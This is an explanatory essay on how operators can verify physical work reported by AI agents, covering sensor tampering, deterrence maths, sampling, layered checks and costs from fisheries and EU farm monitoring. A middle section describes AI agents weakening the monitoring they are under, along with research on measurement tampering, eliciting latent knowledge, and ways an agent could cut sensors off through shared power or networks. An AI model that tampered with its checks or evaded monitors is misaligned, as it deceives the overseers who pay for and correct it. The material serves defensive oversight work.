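On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded by a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport jumped by 4°C and 5°C respectively. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on 15 April the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

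Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used the station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. People bet roughly $1.4 million on the two days combined, more than twice the usual amount. One trader staked $119 on an unlikely temperature on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet. Reported winnings on 6 April range from $14,000 in ABC17 News to almost €30,000 in Euronews (2026).

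An analysis firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump. France's weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation, which the French gambling regulator, ANJ, mentions in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). The suspicion of tampering is strong, but a strange reading and a winning bet don't prove that anyone interfered with the station or show who did.

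Météo-France, which owned the station, had no stake in the bets. It ran the station to help aircraft take off and land safely, but strangers were betting on the readings. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly, told Insurance Journal that false readings at an airport could be dangerous. Hallali noticed the anomaly quickly because the same data was being monitored by Hallali's company, which certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport.

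By 19 April, Polymarket had moved its Paris bets to a station at another airport, Le Bourget, but they still depended on a single station. If it had used the median of three stations, readings of 17°C, 17°C and 22°C would have given 17°C, and a cheat would have had to corrupt two stations to change the result. Even averaging them would have lowered the result to 18.7°C.

### How far one success goes

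Someone determined enough can fool any sensor, so it's more useful to ask how much they would have to corrupt to get a false pass, and whether they could then repeat it for free.

| Case | What a cheat had to corrupt | Could one success be repeated cheaply? | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cities before automation | Local reporting, city by city | Yes, every day, but only in that city | A jump on the day of automation |
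| Outside firms in China | The firm that ran the local stations | Yes, while the firm wanted more contracts | Satellites that recorded no improvement |
| US monitors | Whoever ran the monitor | Yes, on each alert day | Gaps that coincided with alerts |
| Paris airport | One sensor | Perhaps twice in nine days | Other stations nearby |

Repeated tampering earns more money but also leaves more evidence. Mu and colleagues needed many alert days to find a pattern in Jersey City, and could not have concluded much from a single missing day. Many physical tasks, like planting a particular field, happen only once, so there is no pattern from which to detect a false record. The operator then needs a second source, as in Paris.

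People and devices also differ in how the cost of corrupting them grows. Suppose, using invented prices, that corrupting a witness costs $50 per task, while finding a weakness shared by every camera of one model costs $20,000 and using it costs $1 per task. For ten tasks, bribery is much cheaper. Beyond about 400 tasks, exploiting the cameras is cheaper, and at 10,000 tasks it costs $3 per task. The flaw in Nikon's photo signatures was of this kind, since it cast doubt on every certificate the company had issued.

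Bribing many people also increases the risk of being reported. If one witness in ten would report the offer, someone who approaches 20 of them has an 88% chance of meeting at least one who would. Tampering with devices avoids this risk. So a firm with thousands of agents should probably worry most about weaknesses shared by all its sensors or found in the software that judges its photographs, while a farmer with one field has more to fear from a neighbour who would take a $50 bribe.

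### When cheating stops paying

An operator can't make faking impossible, but may be able to make it unprofitable. Let $g$ be the gain from a false pass and $c$ the cost of faking. An auditor checks each task with probability $q$, and a cheat who gets caught loses the gain and pays a penalty $F$. The cheat spends $c$ in any case, so the expected profit is

$$(1-q)\,g - qF - c$$

This is negative, and cheating fails to pay, when

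$$q > \frac{g-c}{g+F}$$

With a gain of $1,000, a faking cost of $50 and a penalty of $4,000, the auditor has to check more than 19% of tasks. With no penalty, that threshold rises to 95%.

The formula assumes that an audit always catches a fake. If it catches only a share $d$, the required $q$ is the same expression divided by $d$. Under the usual rules in Gujarat, auditors caught at most 35% of the readings that were over the limit, and under the new rules at most 86%. Using those as examples of a bad and a good auditor gives:

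| Penalty | Audit catches every fake | Audit catches 86% | Audit catches 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |
| $1,000 | 47.5% | 55% | Impossible |
| $4,000 | 19% | 22% | 54% |
| $9,000 | 9.5% | 11% | 27% |

"Impossible" means that cheating is profitable even if somebody audits every task. Without a penalty, cheating is that profitable if the auditor misses more than one fake in twenty.

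These figures compare cheating with doing nothing. If a worker could instead do the job properly for $600 and keep the other $400, honest work beats faking once $q$ exceeds $(600-50)/5{,}000$, or 11%. Paying workers enough to do the job properly therefore helps deter tampering.

Auditing rarely and punishing heavily may save money, but it can ruin an honest party whose work is wrongly rejected. If audits wrongly reject 2% of finished work and each false fail loses the party $5,000, an honest party loses an average of $19 per task at a 19% audit rate (0.19 × 0.02 × $5,000). Raising the penalty to $49,000 would allow the operator to audit only 1.9% of tasks, and the average loss would still be $19. But each false fail would then lose the party $50,000, which could ruin a small farmer who had planted every seed.

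Audits also have to come as a surprise, because a polluter who knows the schedule can pollute on the other days without being measured. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors have taken measurements once every six days on a schedule known in advance. Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data to show that air quality was significantly worse on the days in between. Cities issued more air-quality warnings on the monitored days, which suggests that local governments contributed to the difference. This was not tampering, because the air really was cleaner when the monitors were running.

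People can also adjust their behaviour to where a reading is taken. *Under the Spotlight*, a study of pollution around investors' visits to factories, cites research by Yang and colleagues (2024) in which Chinese local governments concentrated their clean-up efforts around monitoring stations. An agent can easily look up when a satellite is due, and can make sure the part of the field near the sensor gets the most care. An operator should pick the time and the spot at random and keep both secret until the visit.

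The Paris case complicates the formula in another way, because an operator knows what a task pays but not what other people might gain from the same reading. If someone did tamper with the station to win the $119 bet, the gain was unrelated to the station's running costs or purpose. With a 19% chance of getting caught, deterring tampering for that bet alone would have taken a penalty of about $91,000. Anyone who ties payments to a public sensor should check who else uses it.

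All of this depends on somebody being able to pay $F$. An AI agent owns nothing unless a person gives it an account, and a person can usually replace a closed account with a new one. An agent on its own is therefore in the top row of the table, where only near-constant, near-perfect auditing would work. Somebody with assets has to back its claims, either as an operator who is legally liable for them or by posting a bond, which is money that a party deposits and loses if its claim is found false. An operator that is a shell company with no assets doesn't help. The penalty also has to fall on someone who can correct the agent or shut it down, since software doesn't avoid losing money unless its developer has trained or instructed it to.

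### The guarded diamond

An agent can cheat without anyone intending it to. If it searches for the easiest way to pass a check, it may find a plan that changes the result of the check without doing the task. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under.

Researchers had described the problem in general terms years earlier. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked readers to imagine an AI that guards a diamond. The diamond sits in a building full of cameras, other sensors and machinery, and the AI controls all of it. The setup works as follows:

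1. A model learns to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions.
2. A planning program goes through possible sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.
3. In some of those sequences the diamond stays in place. In others it disappears but the video looks just the same.
4. To make good predictions, the model has to represent what happens to the cameras as well as to the diamond. It may therefore contain the information that separates the two outcomes, even though the video doesn't.

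ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later note, adds the possibility that a fake has replaced the real diamond. The difficulty is getting the model to reveal the information it contains about the diamond. Asking it "is the diamond still there?" requires training it to answer, and people can only reward answers they believe are correct. A model could get full reward either by answering truthfully or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. The two strategies would give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened, and would differ only when the cameras mislead people, which is when the answer matters.

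Five years later, Friedl and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If training gives feedback based only on an agent's behaviour, no method is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that usually work, or methods that also examine the model's internal workings. It is still a good reason for operators to check the field even when an agent has been trained to be honest.

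### Searching the model for signs of tampering

The hope that a model's internals might expose tampering led to a series of experiments. In 2023, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), turned the diamond into a test. They built four collections of text examples, each with several measurements of whether some outcome had happened:

- short programs in which a diamond may or may not remain in a vault
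- stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target, and sometimes plans to make an auditor believe it has
- passages of text that a language model rewrites according to conditions, where the question is whether one particular condition applied
- computer functions that pass all their tests but may still be wrong

Each collection has an easy part, where the measurements are always right, and a harder part that includes false passes. In the diamond programs, 40% of the 20,000 harder training examples were genuine passes and 10% were false ones. A detector could learn from the measurements but not from the true answers in the harder part. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random genuine pass above a random false one, so guessing would score 50%.

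The team's techniques beat simple baselines on three of the four collections but did worse than them on the functions, which most resemble ordinary programming work. On the profit stories, even the best technique was far from perfect. Partly successful tampering tends to make measurements disagree, so that technique learned from cases of disagreement, an approach that also works for weather stations.

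Roger and colleagues created the false passes themselves, without training any AI to tamper. A comment on their post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* questioned whether the approach would be much use, arguing that for most important tasks nobody can build enough robust, overlapping measurements. That may be less of a problem for a cornfield, which people can photograph, probe and walk across, than for something like good medical advice.

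*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) later tested detectors that look for anything unusual in a model's internal activity, whatever the cause. The researchers trained two small models to answer correctly when a question contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. The detectors learned what normal activity looked like from easy, correctly answered questions, then had to flag answers that used the faulty rule on hard ones. On the same scale, where 50% is guessing, the best method averaged about 94% for one model and 79% for the other. For the second model, results on everything except arithmetic were below 80%, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

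An earlier version of the test was too easy because it used only two names, and the detectors were partly recognising those names. With more names, most scores got worse. An operator who reads that a detector works should ask what else it could have been detecting.

Getting models to reveal what they know has gone somewhat better. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it, then tried to help an AI auditor guess it. Many of their techniques beat simple baselines. The most effective ones needed no access to the models' internals, so they could suit operators, who usually rent a model and can't look inside it. But unlike someone wondering about a field in Iowa, the researchers knew that there was a secret and could check the guesses.

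*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) argues that many earlier detectors are vulnerable to a model that obscures its internal activity, and proposes testing how well trusted examples explain an output. None of these experiments involved a physical sensor or a paid task. For now, an operator could use such a detector to decide which tasks to inspect in person, but shouldn't release payment just because it flagged nothing.

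### What independence requires

A much simpler proposal is to use sensors that the agent doesn't control. On this view, the agent's goals and internals don't matter if it can't touch the sensor. Satellites revealed the discrepancy in China and neighbouring stations revealed the jump in Paris without anyone needing a theory of honesty.

Requiring independent sensors to agree is the best protection available, but the whole path from the event to the check has to be independent. Suppose an operator installs three soil sensors in a greenhouse, and each wrongly indicates a watered bed 5% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together once in 8,000 tasks. But if all three send their readings through one network box, and a fault or an intruder there makes them all indicate a watered bed 1% of the time, the chance of a unanimous false pass rises to about 1%, roughly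 80 times higher. Adding a fourth sensor on the same box would hardly change it.

Sensors may share a power supply, a network connection or a data account with the agent they monitor, and each can let the agent keep readings from the operator. An agent that manages a greenhouse may control the electricity, and if the sensors use the same circuit, it can shut them all off, perhaps while trying to save energy. An agent that controls the network connection can delay or block an unwelcome reading without altering it. If the readings go into an account that the agent manages, the operator receives only what the agent passes on, much as investigators depended on car companies for the crash data from those companies' cars.

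A battery-powered logger that sends signed readings straight to the operator over its own mobile connection avoids all three. The agent can receive a copy if it needs one, but it shouldn't have permission to change the logger's settings or delete its files. The operator can also hold back one kind of measurement and use it only for checking. A discussion of the diamond problem, *some hacky elk ideas*, points out that this works best if faking the extra measurement would take separate work from faking the others. A second camera beside the first therefore adds little. A water meter on the supply pipe would add more, because faking the camera image wouldn't change the meter's reading.

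A monitor can also lose its independence over time, as seems to have happened in China when local governments became customers of the firms that monitored them. An operator who hires a sensor company to check on agents should look into the company's other customers more than once.

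## What each kind of check costs and how it scales

For most tasks, putting independent sensors on every field and sending a second witness after the first would cost more than the work itself. Which checks an operator can afford depends largely on the number of tasks, because sensors and people cost money in different ways.

### The break-even point

Each kind of check has a fixed cost, which stays the same however many tasks the operator checks, and a cost per check. For a sensor system, the fixed cost covers the devices, their calibration, the model that interprets the readings, and reference data for testing the model. Reference data can be expensive because people usually have to produce it. To test their map of the world's forests in 2020, researchers needed expert labels for more than 21,000 locations.

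Each sensor check costs little, perhaps a small amount for data and computing. With human witnesses, the cost per check makes up most of the total because every visit requires wages and travel. Errors add further costs, including any losses from a wrong verdict and the expense of having someone look again when a check rejects a task or can't reach a verdict.

Suppose a sensor system costs $K$ a year plus $m$ per check, and a person costs $h$ per check. For $N$ checks a year, the sensors cost $K + mN$ and people cost $hN$, so sensors are cheaper when

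$$N > \frac{K}{h-m}$$

With $K$ = \$20,000, $m$ = \$0.50 and $h$ = \$25 (the median offer on RentAHuman), the break-even point is about 816 checks a year.

That figure assumes that the sensors need no further upkeep and that nobody has to review their verdicts. If upkeep adds $U$ a year, and a person reviews a share $r$ of the tasks at a cost of $v$ each, the condition becomes

$$N > \frac{K+U}{h-m-rv}$$

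The table uses \$5,000 for upkeep and \$25 per review. The first review rate, 6.4%, is the share of the 10,000 tasks in the invented example that the check rejected. The second, 32.5%, is the share of Chen's robot clips that were too unclear to judge.

| Upkeep | Tasks that a person reviews | Break-even, checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 816 |
| \$5,000 | None | 1,020 |
| None | 6.4% | 873 |
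| None | 32.5% | 1,221 |
| \$5,000 | 32.5% | 1,527 |

Some sensor systems never break even. If a sensor refers 41% of tasks to an expert who charges \$60, sensing and review together cost slightly more per task than sending a person to check every task at \$25 each.

The cost of an automated check also depends on how many checks each device performs. One model that judges photographs can serve every task, so its cost per task keeps falling as tasks increase. A soil probe serves only one field. If a probe costs \$300 a year, it is cheaper than \$25 visits only when that field needs more than 12 checks a year, regardless of how many other fields the operator owns. For a crop planted once a year, the visit is cheaper.

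### Observers and cameras on Alaskan fishing boats

Fisheries regulators in the United States have paid for both human observers and cameras for years, so their budgets show what each costs in practice. Observers sail with the crew and record the catch. Cameras film the deck, and reviewers on shore watch the video afterwards.

NOAA Fisheries' *North Pacific Observer Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the average cost of a human observer as \$405 a day on boats that must carry one on every trip, and \$1,638 a day on boats where the agency picks trips at random. An observer in the first group typically boards once and stays for 60 to 90 days, while one in the second stays for one to five days and then travels to another boat, often in a small, remote port. The government pays the contractor only for days on the job, so the daily rate also has to cover training and waiting. Federal rules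 on wages and travel expenses raise the cost further.

Random visits are the hardest kind of check to prepare for, but their unpredictability also makes them expensive. Surprise inspections of scattered farms will probably cost an operator well over \$25 each.

For cameras on boats that fish with hooks or pots, NOAA Fisheries (2026) budgets \$4,885 per boat per year for upkeep and management. At that rate, the 177 boats with cameras in 2024 would have cost about \$865,000, or roughly \$3,500 for each of the 248 trips that reviewers watched. An observer on a random trip costs that much in a little over two days. Cameras therefore have a cost advantage on longer trips, but the \$3,500 excludes the reviewers' time and the installation, which a separate grant from Congress pays for.

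According to the annual report, a camera costs about as much to maintain on a boat that fishes once a year as on one that fishes every week. The agency received requests for ten boats to join the camera programme for 2026 and refused six, five of which had no recent fishing history or made too few trips to justify the cost. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Challenges, Opportunities, and Costs of Electronic Fisheries Monitoring* supports this with a cost model in which observers are generally cheaper than cameras when there is very little fishing.

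Cameras can also cost more than human observers in total but less per trip. NOAA Fisheries (2015) compared the two for a hypothetical fleet of 20 boats in New England. Putting observers on 18% of sea days would cost \$632,400 a year, or \$1,757 per observed trip. Cameras would cost the fleet just over \$1 million, or \$506 for every trip it made, not counting the agency's own costs. The cheaper choice depends on whether the regulator needs evidence about every trip or only a sample. The Environmental Defense Fund found that cameras could cost from 50% to 150% as much as observers across real and modelled fisheries.

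People still have to review the video. In 2024 the Alaskan programme selected 296 trips by hook and pot boats for filming. At the end of the year, 48 were still waiting for review because of a backlog and a temporary one-third cut in the review staff for these boats, who number only three at full strength. In the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands, reviewers covered 49% of the camera boats' trips, compared with the 74% the agency had planned. An hour of handling pots takes nearly an hour to review. For boats using a single pot at a time, reviewers watch only every third pot.

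Cameras also collect less than a person does. NOAA Fisheries lists what each method records, including the following:

| | Observer on board | Camera on a hook or pot boat |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fish of each species | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of each species | Yes | No |
| Which of several similar species | Yes | No |
| Sex, length and age | Yes | No |
| Use of gear that keeps seabirds away | Yes | Yes |
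| Injured or dead marine mammals | Yes | Partly |

Reviewers can tell from video that a crab is a king crab, but not which species. NOAA Fisheries estimates the mix from crabs that observers have examined on other boats, so video review, though cheaper, still depends on people for reference data. Cameras work best for simple checks. On pollock trawlers, they mainly have to show that the crew keeps its whole catch, and observers at the processing plant sample it. NOAA Fisheries (2015) likewise suggested that cameras may be most cost-effective for checking compliance, and found people more cost-efficient for accounting for the catch.

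Either kind of monitoring may change how a crew fishes. On hook and pot boats in the Gulf of Alaska, trips with an observer were about 10% shorter than trips without one. Trips with the camera on were about as long as the others, but the boats landed about 24% more species, perhaps because crews kept fish they would otherwise have thrown back. A sample of monitored trips may therefore not represent the rest.

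Observers also face danger that a camera doesn't. Rogers and Squires say tuna fisheries have struggled to use observers partly because of cost, logistics, and difficult or unsafe working conditions. On longline boats, which trail long lines of baited hooks, monitoring covers 5% or less of activity. *Exploring Electronic Monitoring for New England Groundfish Fishery* (2015), from GMRI, a marine research institute in Maine, reports that monitors in New England often have little experience at sea and that many captains consider them a needless risk on a crowded deck. At a dangerous site, an operator may reasonably choose a sensor even below the break-even point.

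### Four-minute phone calls in Telangana

Sometimes the cheapest witness is someone who is already there and only has to be phoned. In May 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began handing out about \$0.9 billion in cheques to 5.7 million farmers to help them buy seed and fertiliser before the monsoon. Agricultural officers, each responsible for about 10,000 farmers, organised village meetings to distribute the cheques.

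Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, tested whether phoning farmers would make the officers do this better. The experiment went like this:

1. The researchers picked 122 of the 498 officers at random. Before the distribution began, the state's commissioner of agriculture told these officers that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers.
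2. The call centre tried a random sample of farmers with listed numbers, up to six times each. It asked whether and when they had received and cashed their cheques, and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. A completed interview took four minutes on average.
3. The government sent the chosen officers and their supervisors a report comparing each officer's results with others'.
4. The researchers judged the effect from bank records for all the farmers, including those the call centre never phoned.

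Where officers expected the calls, the share of farmers who cashed their cheques before the monsoon was 2.4 percentage points higher than the 69% elsewhere. The share who ever cashed them was 1.3 points higher than the 83% elsewhere, which reduced the share who never did by 7.8%. Farmers without a listed phone number benefited about as much as the others, so the officers didn't just focus on people who might get a call.

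The calls in these areas cost about \$36,000, or between \$3 and \$4 per completed interview. They led to about \$1 million in additional payments, so each extra dollar delivered cost 3.6 cents. The 3.6-cent figure is uncertain because the 1.3-point increase has a standard error of 0.64 points, and the true cost could be much higher or somewhat lower. But even at several times that cost, the calls would have been a cheap way to get money to farmers.

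The reports went out after farmers had cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash, so the improvement came from officers expecting to be monitored. The calls reached fewer than 1% of farmers in the monitored areas. That is encouraging for anyone who can't afford to check every task, but the officers had careers and reputations to protect. An AI agent may not respond to a warning that it will be monitored, though the people and firms it hires might.

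Phone calls also have limits as evidence. The farmers' answers about cashing their cheques matched the bank records in 88.6% of cases. At that rate, an operator who paid for each task based on one call would make many mistakes, though the average of many calls would still be useful. The farmers also knew for certain whether they had received a cheque. Muralidharan and colleagues expect calls to work less well for things people experience only indirectly, such as the upkeep of public facilities. The Javanese villagers, for example, didn't notice that their road was too thin.

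### Will checking become the scarce resource?

An operator can start a thousand more agents in minutes by paying for more computing, but can't add inspectors that quickly. A new fisheries observer in Alaska has to take a three-week course before the first trip. If a visit takes an hour including travel, one inspector can make about 2,000 a year. To visit every task, an operator would need five full-time inspectors for 10,000 tasks a year and 50 for 100,000.

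In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around the costs of automating tasks and verifying the results. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can. They argue that the cost to automate a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, while the cost to verify it falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and on how long the results take to appear. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and verification limits how much useful work the economy gets from agents.

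In this theory, the most worrying tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm that lets agents do such tasks unchecked keeps the savings and passes much of the risk to others. Skipping a \$25 inspection on 10,000 tasks saves \$250,000, and if the work the agents failed to do mostly harms neighbours or later buyers, the firm has little reason to pay for inspections.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good human checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it as juniors, and agents are taking over junior tasks. Experts who write down what they know to train AI may be helping to replace themselves.

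The theory is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but it is a model rather than a measurement. There are also several reasons to think the problem will be smaller for physical tasks.

Physical work can't multiply as fast as digital work, because every task needs a machine or a person to carry it out. Checking the work can also be quicker than doing it. Looking at a painted fence, for example, takes less time than painting it, and an agent that can hire a painter can presumably find someone to inspect the fence. Human inspection is less practical when one machine does a task on a huge scale, or when the work leaves little to see.

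AI can also make checking cheaper. It can review photographs and video at any hour, and the better AI judges of robot videos were right over 90% of the time in familiar settings. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both may share the same blind spots. This risk is serious if both models read the same worker's report, but much smaller if the checker has independent evidence, such as a seed count or a water meter reading.

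Cheaper review may save less than it seems, however. NOAA Fisheries' *Updated Cost Estimates for Agenda Item I.5.a Supplemental NMFS Report 4* (2015) breaks down the cost of cameras on West Coast boats, assuming that people watch all the video. For boats delivering to shore, the total was about \$432 per trip, including \$86 for review, \$125 for data storage and \$135 for technicians' field service. For boats delivering to ships at sea, review was only 9% of the cost. Free review software would therefore have cut the total by a fifth at most. Storage has become cheaper since 2015, so review may now be a larger share, but technicians still have to service the cameras in the field.

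### What 300 random checks can show

The strongest reply to the scarcity argument is that nobody needs to check everything. Suppose a share $p$ of an agent's reports are false. If an inspector checks $n$ of them at random and never misses a false one, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of reports are false, 300 random checks have a probability of $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, of catching at least one false report. For a 95% chance when a fraction $p$ of reports is false, it takes about $3/p$ checks. The total number of tasks hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so at \$25 each, 300 visits cost \$7,500 whether the agents did 10,000 tasks or 10 million.

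Inspectors miss some false reports, so they need to make more checks. If they catch only a share $d$ of the false reports they check, $pd$ replaces $p$ in the formula. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. The rates of 86% and 35% are again best-case figures for Gujarat's auditors.

| Share of reports that are false | Inspector catches all | Inspector catches 86% | Inspector catches 35% |
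|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 69 | 170 |
| 1% | 299 | 347 | 855 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,482 | 8,558 |

Checking a sample of reports can show that some are false without finding most of them. If 100 of 10,000 reports are false, 300 checks will find about three, and the operator will still pay for most of the other 97. With three false reports in 300, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. That estimate may be enough to decide whether to keep using an agent, but not whether to pay for a particular field.

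An operator who wants to compare contractors needs a separate sample for each one, so 50 contractors would take 15,000 checks instead of 300. Officials in Telangana had this problem because only about 70 farmers per monitored area completed a phone interview. When Muralidharan and colleagues used the interviews to rank pairs of officers in the same district, the order disagreed with bank records 31% of the time, mostly because the samples were small. The researchers thought the data were good enough for deciding which officers to push for more effort, but perhaps not for deciding suspensions or promotions.

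Catalini and colleagues' argument holds up best for rare disasters. If one task in 10,000 floods a neighbour's land or poisons a well, an operator would need to check about 30,000 tasks at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. For harm like that, the operator needs a sensor that monitors every task, or a phone number that neighbours can call to report it.

A percentage fee can fund sampling for ordinary failures, so that the budget grows with the amount of work. Alaska pays for much of its random monitoring of fishing with a fee of 1.65% of the value of the catch. The same fee on 20,000 tasks worth \$25 each would raise \$8,250, enough for 330 visits at \$25. On 2,000 tasks, the fee would pay for only 33 visits, so a small operator would have to charge a much higher fee or accept a weaker check.

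## Layered checks: sensors first, people for the doubtful cases

An operator deciding whether to pay for work on a particular field needs a verdict on that field, but sending a person to check every task is usually too expensive. In a layered check, the operator runs a cheap check on every task, then a more expensive one on the tasks that look doubtful and a few others picked at random. Governments already check millions of farm plots this way, mostly to decide who gets paid.

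### From a claim to an appeal

For a field that an agent reports as planted, a layered check could work like this:

1. The agent, or the worker it hired, files a claim with the date and the coordinates of the field.
2. Software compares the claim with satellite images or other sensor data and returns one of three verdicts: confirmed, refuted or unclear.
3. If the verdict is refuted or unclear, the operator asks the worker for a geotagged photo, which records where and when the phone took it.
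4. If the photo doesn't settle the matter, a person visits the field. Visitors also go to some of the confirmed fields, chosen at random.
5. A worker who disagrees with the outcome can appeal to somebody who had no part in it.

Suppose again that agents finish 9,500 of 10,000 tasks. In this invented example, the software makes the same number of mistakes as the pass-or-reject check described earlier, but it can also return "unclear":

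| | Confirmed | Unclear | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task finished | 7,600 | 1,710 | 190 | 9,500 |
| Task not finished | 50 | 150 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 7,650 | 1,860 | 490 | 10,000 |

The operator asks for 2,350 photos. Suppose reviewers accept the photo for 80% of the finished tasks and wrongly accept it for 20% of the unfinished ones. That leaves 740 tasks to visit. At \$0.50 per automatic verdict, \$2 per photo and \$25 per visit, the total is \$28,200, plus the fixed cost of the sensors. Visiting every task would cost \$250,000.

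The photos save money, but they also give unfinished tasks a second chance to pass, and 90 more of them do. Without the photos, the operator would have to visit all 2,350 doubtful tasks, which would cost about \$35,550 more. The photo layer is therefore worth having only if a false pass costs the operator less than about \$395.

The random visits matter because no later layer checks the 50 unfinished tasks that the software confirmed. If visitors recognize every unfinished task they visit, 300 visits to confirmed fields have about an 86% chance of finding at least one of the 50.

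### What the layers must not share

Layers that share a weakness can fail together, like soil sensors that share a network box. Suppose the software wrongly confirms 10% of unfinished tasks, photo reviewers wrongly accept 20%, and a task has to pass both checks. If the errors are independent, 2% of unfinished tasks will get through, but if whatever fools the software also fools the reviewers, 10% will.

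| Layer | What it must not share with the layer before | How a shared error could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic verdict | Data that only the claimant supplied | The claimant gives the coordinates of a neighbour's planted field |
| Photo | The images, labels or model behind the verdict | Software that learned from past satellite verdicts reviews the photo |
| Visit | The photographer, or a fee that depends on the answer | The worker who took the photo recommends the visitor |
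| Appeal | The person who made the decision | An inspector reviews their own visit |

A satellite independent of the claimant can still observe the wrong field if the claimant chose the coordinates. Checking claims against official land records can help. India's crop insurance scheme does this in ten states, where about 85% of the insured area has passed the check, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana* (2026).

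The photo is independent of the satellite, but it usually comes from the worker who wants to be paid, so it isn't independent of the claim. The visitor should be independent of both, and probably shouldn't be told what the earlier layers concluded.

### Satellite checks on European farm subsidies

The European Union pays farmers partly according to the land they farm, so its paying agencies need to know whether the land is in use and what grows there. They used to rely on inspectors. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Auditors look at new imaging technologies for monitoring the CAP* (2019) reports about 900,000 on-the-spot checks a year, which reached only about 5% of the farmers who applied for aid.

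Since 2018, agencies have been able to use Sentinel images instead, along with drones and geotagged photos. According to the European Court of Auditors, the software identifies crops and detects ploughing, mowing and harvesting on individual parcels throughout the growing season. The current version, called the Area Monitoring System, is compulsory for all member states. In Ireland it covers about 1.3 million parcels and gives each a green, yellow or red result, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *AMS checking compliance with ACRES actions* (2026).

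No well-established EU-wide figure exists for the share of parcels that stay unclear. It probably varies a lot from country to country, because small parcels are harder to monitor. A 2018 Council of the European Union document records an objection to making the system compulsory. The objection cited a technical paper that said satellites couldn't monitor parcels under half a hectare, and added that more than 60% of the parcels in mainland Portugal were that small. The European Commission still strongly opposed making the system optional. Farmer Fred's corn plot in Iowa is less than a tenth of a hectare, so it would have needed a photo or a visit.

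Agriland's *Over 5,500 AMS notifications sent to farmers this year* reports the Irish agriculture department's count of notifications sent since June. If each concerned one parcel, they would cover about 0.4% of Ireland's parcels. But one notification might cover several parcels, and the software may be unable to judge other parcels whose farmers were never contacted. If even 1% of Ireland's parcels needed a visit, that would mean 13,000 visits, enough to keep six or seven inspectors busy for a year.

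A farmer can often settle a doubtful case by sending a geotagged photo, and an inspector can visit if the photo isn't enough. But *Quality of Sentinel images for CAP monitoring* (2023), from EuroGeographics, the association of Europe's mapping agencies, calls the need for such secondary evidence the main limitation of the new system. It also says the thresholds behind the coloured results are difficult to choose and a bit arbitrary. People found the software's results hard to understand, and EuroGeographics recommended at least letting farmers see the images. A farmer who can't see them can't tell if the software assessed the wrong field.

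Sometimes a doubtful parcel isn't worth checking. If it brings in €50 of aid and a visit costs €60, paying the claim is cheaper than checking it. In early guidance, the European Commission asked agencies to assess how fragmented the land was and how much small parcels mattered to processing a farm's application.

There is less evidence on cost and accuracy than one would expect for a system this large. In *Greater use of new imaging technologies needed in agri-monitoring, say EU Auditors* (2020), the European Court of Auditors called the satellites a potential game-changer and said that monitoring could make checks cheaper, but did not report that it had. According to the court's full report (2020), 15 paying agencies had used the method in 2019, and only selectively. Progress was slower on environmental rules than on payments by area, and the Commission was still looking for ways to reduce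 the number of parcels that needed follow-up.

EU member states now have to assess the quality of their monitoring every year. As in any layered check, errors can overlap, so one parcel can have both a wrongly measured area and a wrong eligibility decision. If 3% of the land has the first error and 4% has the second, the share with any error could be from 4% to 7%. The rules, on EUR-Lex, therefore call for testing both on the same sample of parcels, so that assessors can count the overlap once.

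Researchers are also using satellites to choose which farm parcels people should check. Assouline, Loudjani and colleagues (2026) compare farmers' declarations with a European land-cover map and a Sentinel-2 vegetation index to pick out parcels that need closer verification. An operator could similarly compare an agent's reports with other records and send people to check where they disagree.

### Coffee, coordinates and the EU's deforestation rules

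The EU Deforestation Regulation applies a similar sequence to imports. It covers seven commodities, including coffee, cocoa and palm oil, and bars products from land that somebody cleared of forest after 31 December 2020. The check has four parts:

1. The company that first puts the product on the EU market files a declaration that it has investigated the product's origin and found no more than a negligible risk.
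2. The declaration includes the coordinates of every plot where the crop grew. Plots over four hectares need a full outline, while a single point is enough for smaller ones.
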